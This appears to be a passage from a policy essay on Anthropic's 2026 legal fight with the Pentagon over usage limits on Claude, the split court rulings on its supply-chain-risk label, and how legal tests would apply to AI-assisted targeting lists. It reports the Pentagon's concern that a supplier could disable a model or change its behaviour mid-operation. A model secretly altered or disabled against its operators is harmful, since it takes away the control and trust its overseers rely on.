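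Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon explicitly forbade using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. But according to a federal court ruling in San Francisco, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the models.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have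 a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude it from sensitive contracts. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

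The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, while officers were still using Claude through Maven to help choose bombing targets. On its face, the contract's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not forbid this, because officers were supposed to approve each target. The ban, like the directive, did not cover AI that helps people choose targets, and the two sides were arguing about weapons that act alone.

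Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
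| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. The district court found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court's majority considered future versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and its good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law.

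Both descriptions can be accurate. Park's argument about vendors' training supports the majority, since a customer may be unable to change a model's recommendations by rewording its request. But the argument applies to every company that trains a model, so it is a much better reason for an army to test each new version than to consider one supplier a special danger. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

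Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while the San Francisco ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

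### A supplier or an elected government

Hegseth's side has the stronger argument about who should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. Amodei accepted the general point, saying that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds a practical concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan confidently if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

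The ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not cover a Patriot battery firing automatically at a missile. If the parties disagreed during an attack, somebody would have to interpret the contract. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. That would have given a company some authority over decisions in an operation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

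Anthropic's case is better on reliability than on surveillance. A company that has trained and tested a model may know its failures better than the customer does, and refusing to sell it for a task it performs badly is ordinary commercial caution. The claim that a model will perform badly is a prediction that the Pentagon can test, and the answer may change with the next version. The surveillance limit depends much more on a judgment about what a democracy should permit. A company can refuse to take part in surveillance, but it can't settle that question for the country.

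The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the district court said the Pentagon was free to choose one. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They still disagree about whether the government may also punish a company for refusing. If it can, every other supplier will find it harder to report that its model isn't ready for a task. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

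A supplier's limit is also fragile, because a competitor can offer a similar model without it. An "all lawful uses" rule permits whatever the law has not addressed, and few laws address autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite its own Directive 3000.09, and the Geneva talks produced no prohibition. Congress could set a limit that would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for that limit.

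### The SCHUFA test applied to a target list

What follows is an exercise. The GDPR does not cover national security, and no court could apply Article 22 to the war in Gaza.

Lavender, as Israeli officers described it, resembles SCHUFA's software. It gave a person a score based on personal data, and that score could lead to the person's death. Whether the score counts as a decision depends on whether officers drew strongly on it. It does if they took 20 seconds and checked only that the target was a man, as one of them said, but probably does not if analysts examined the evidence independently, as the Israeli military says.

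Records could help settle whether officers were exercising judgment, but the approval rate alone would not. Suppose officers approved 970 of 1,000 names. If the 30 they rejected were all women, they were removing an obvious kind of error, and the score still determined which men were treated as militants. If they rejected most of the names where other intelligence contradicted the score, they were exercising judgment, even with the same 97% approval rate.

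If the test were met, the approving officer would share responsibility with the people who produced the list. The intelligence unit would have to justify the data it chose and the threshold it set, as SCHUFA had to answer for its scores.

The table extends the exercise to the other rules, as if no military exemption applied and targeting software counted as high-risk under the AI Act.

| Rule | Names approved in 20 seconds | Names examined in depth | Ranked list of buildings |
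|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA test | The score is the decision | Probably a human decision, unless officers still follow nearly every score | Mostly outside, because the data describe places |
| UK test | Probably no meaningful involvement | Meaningful involvement | Mostly outside, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design must help officers resist and override the advice | Same duty | Same duty |
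| Directive 3000.09, the UN definition and Anthropic's ban | Largely outside, because a person approves | Largely outside | Largely outside |

The last column matters because of the school at Minab. Data protection law protects people whose data an organisation processes, but the children there were not in the file. Article 14 comes closer to protecting them, since a well-designed system might have shown the officer how old the entry was, but it would not have made anyone check the site again.

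An army could also pass the SCHUFA test by having officers reject one name in five at random. The list would no longer determine almost every outcome, but the names they approved would be no more accurate. To prevent this, a rule would have to require officers to record why they rejected a name, and require someone to compare those reasons with what the army learned later. The Pentagon could start by extending Directive 3000.09 to software that proposes targets, and by requiring every unit that uses such software to keep this record.
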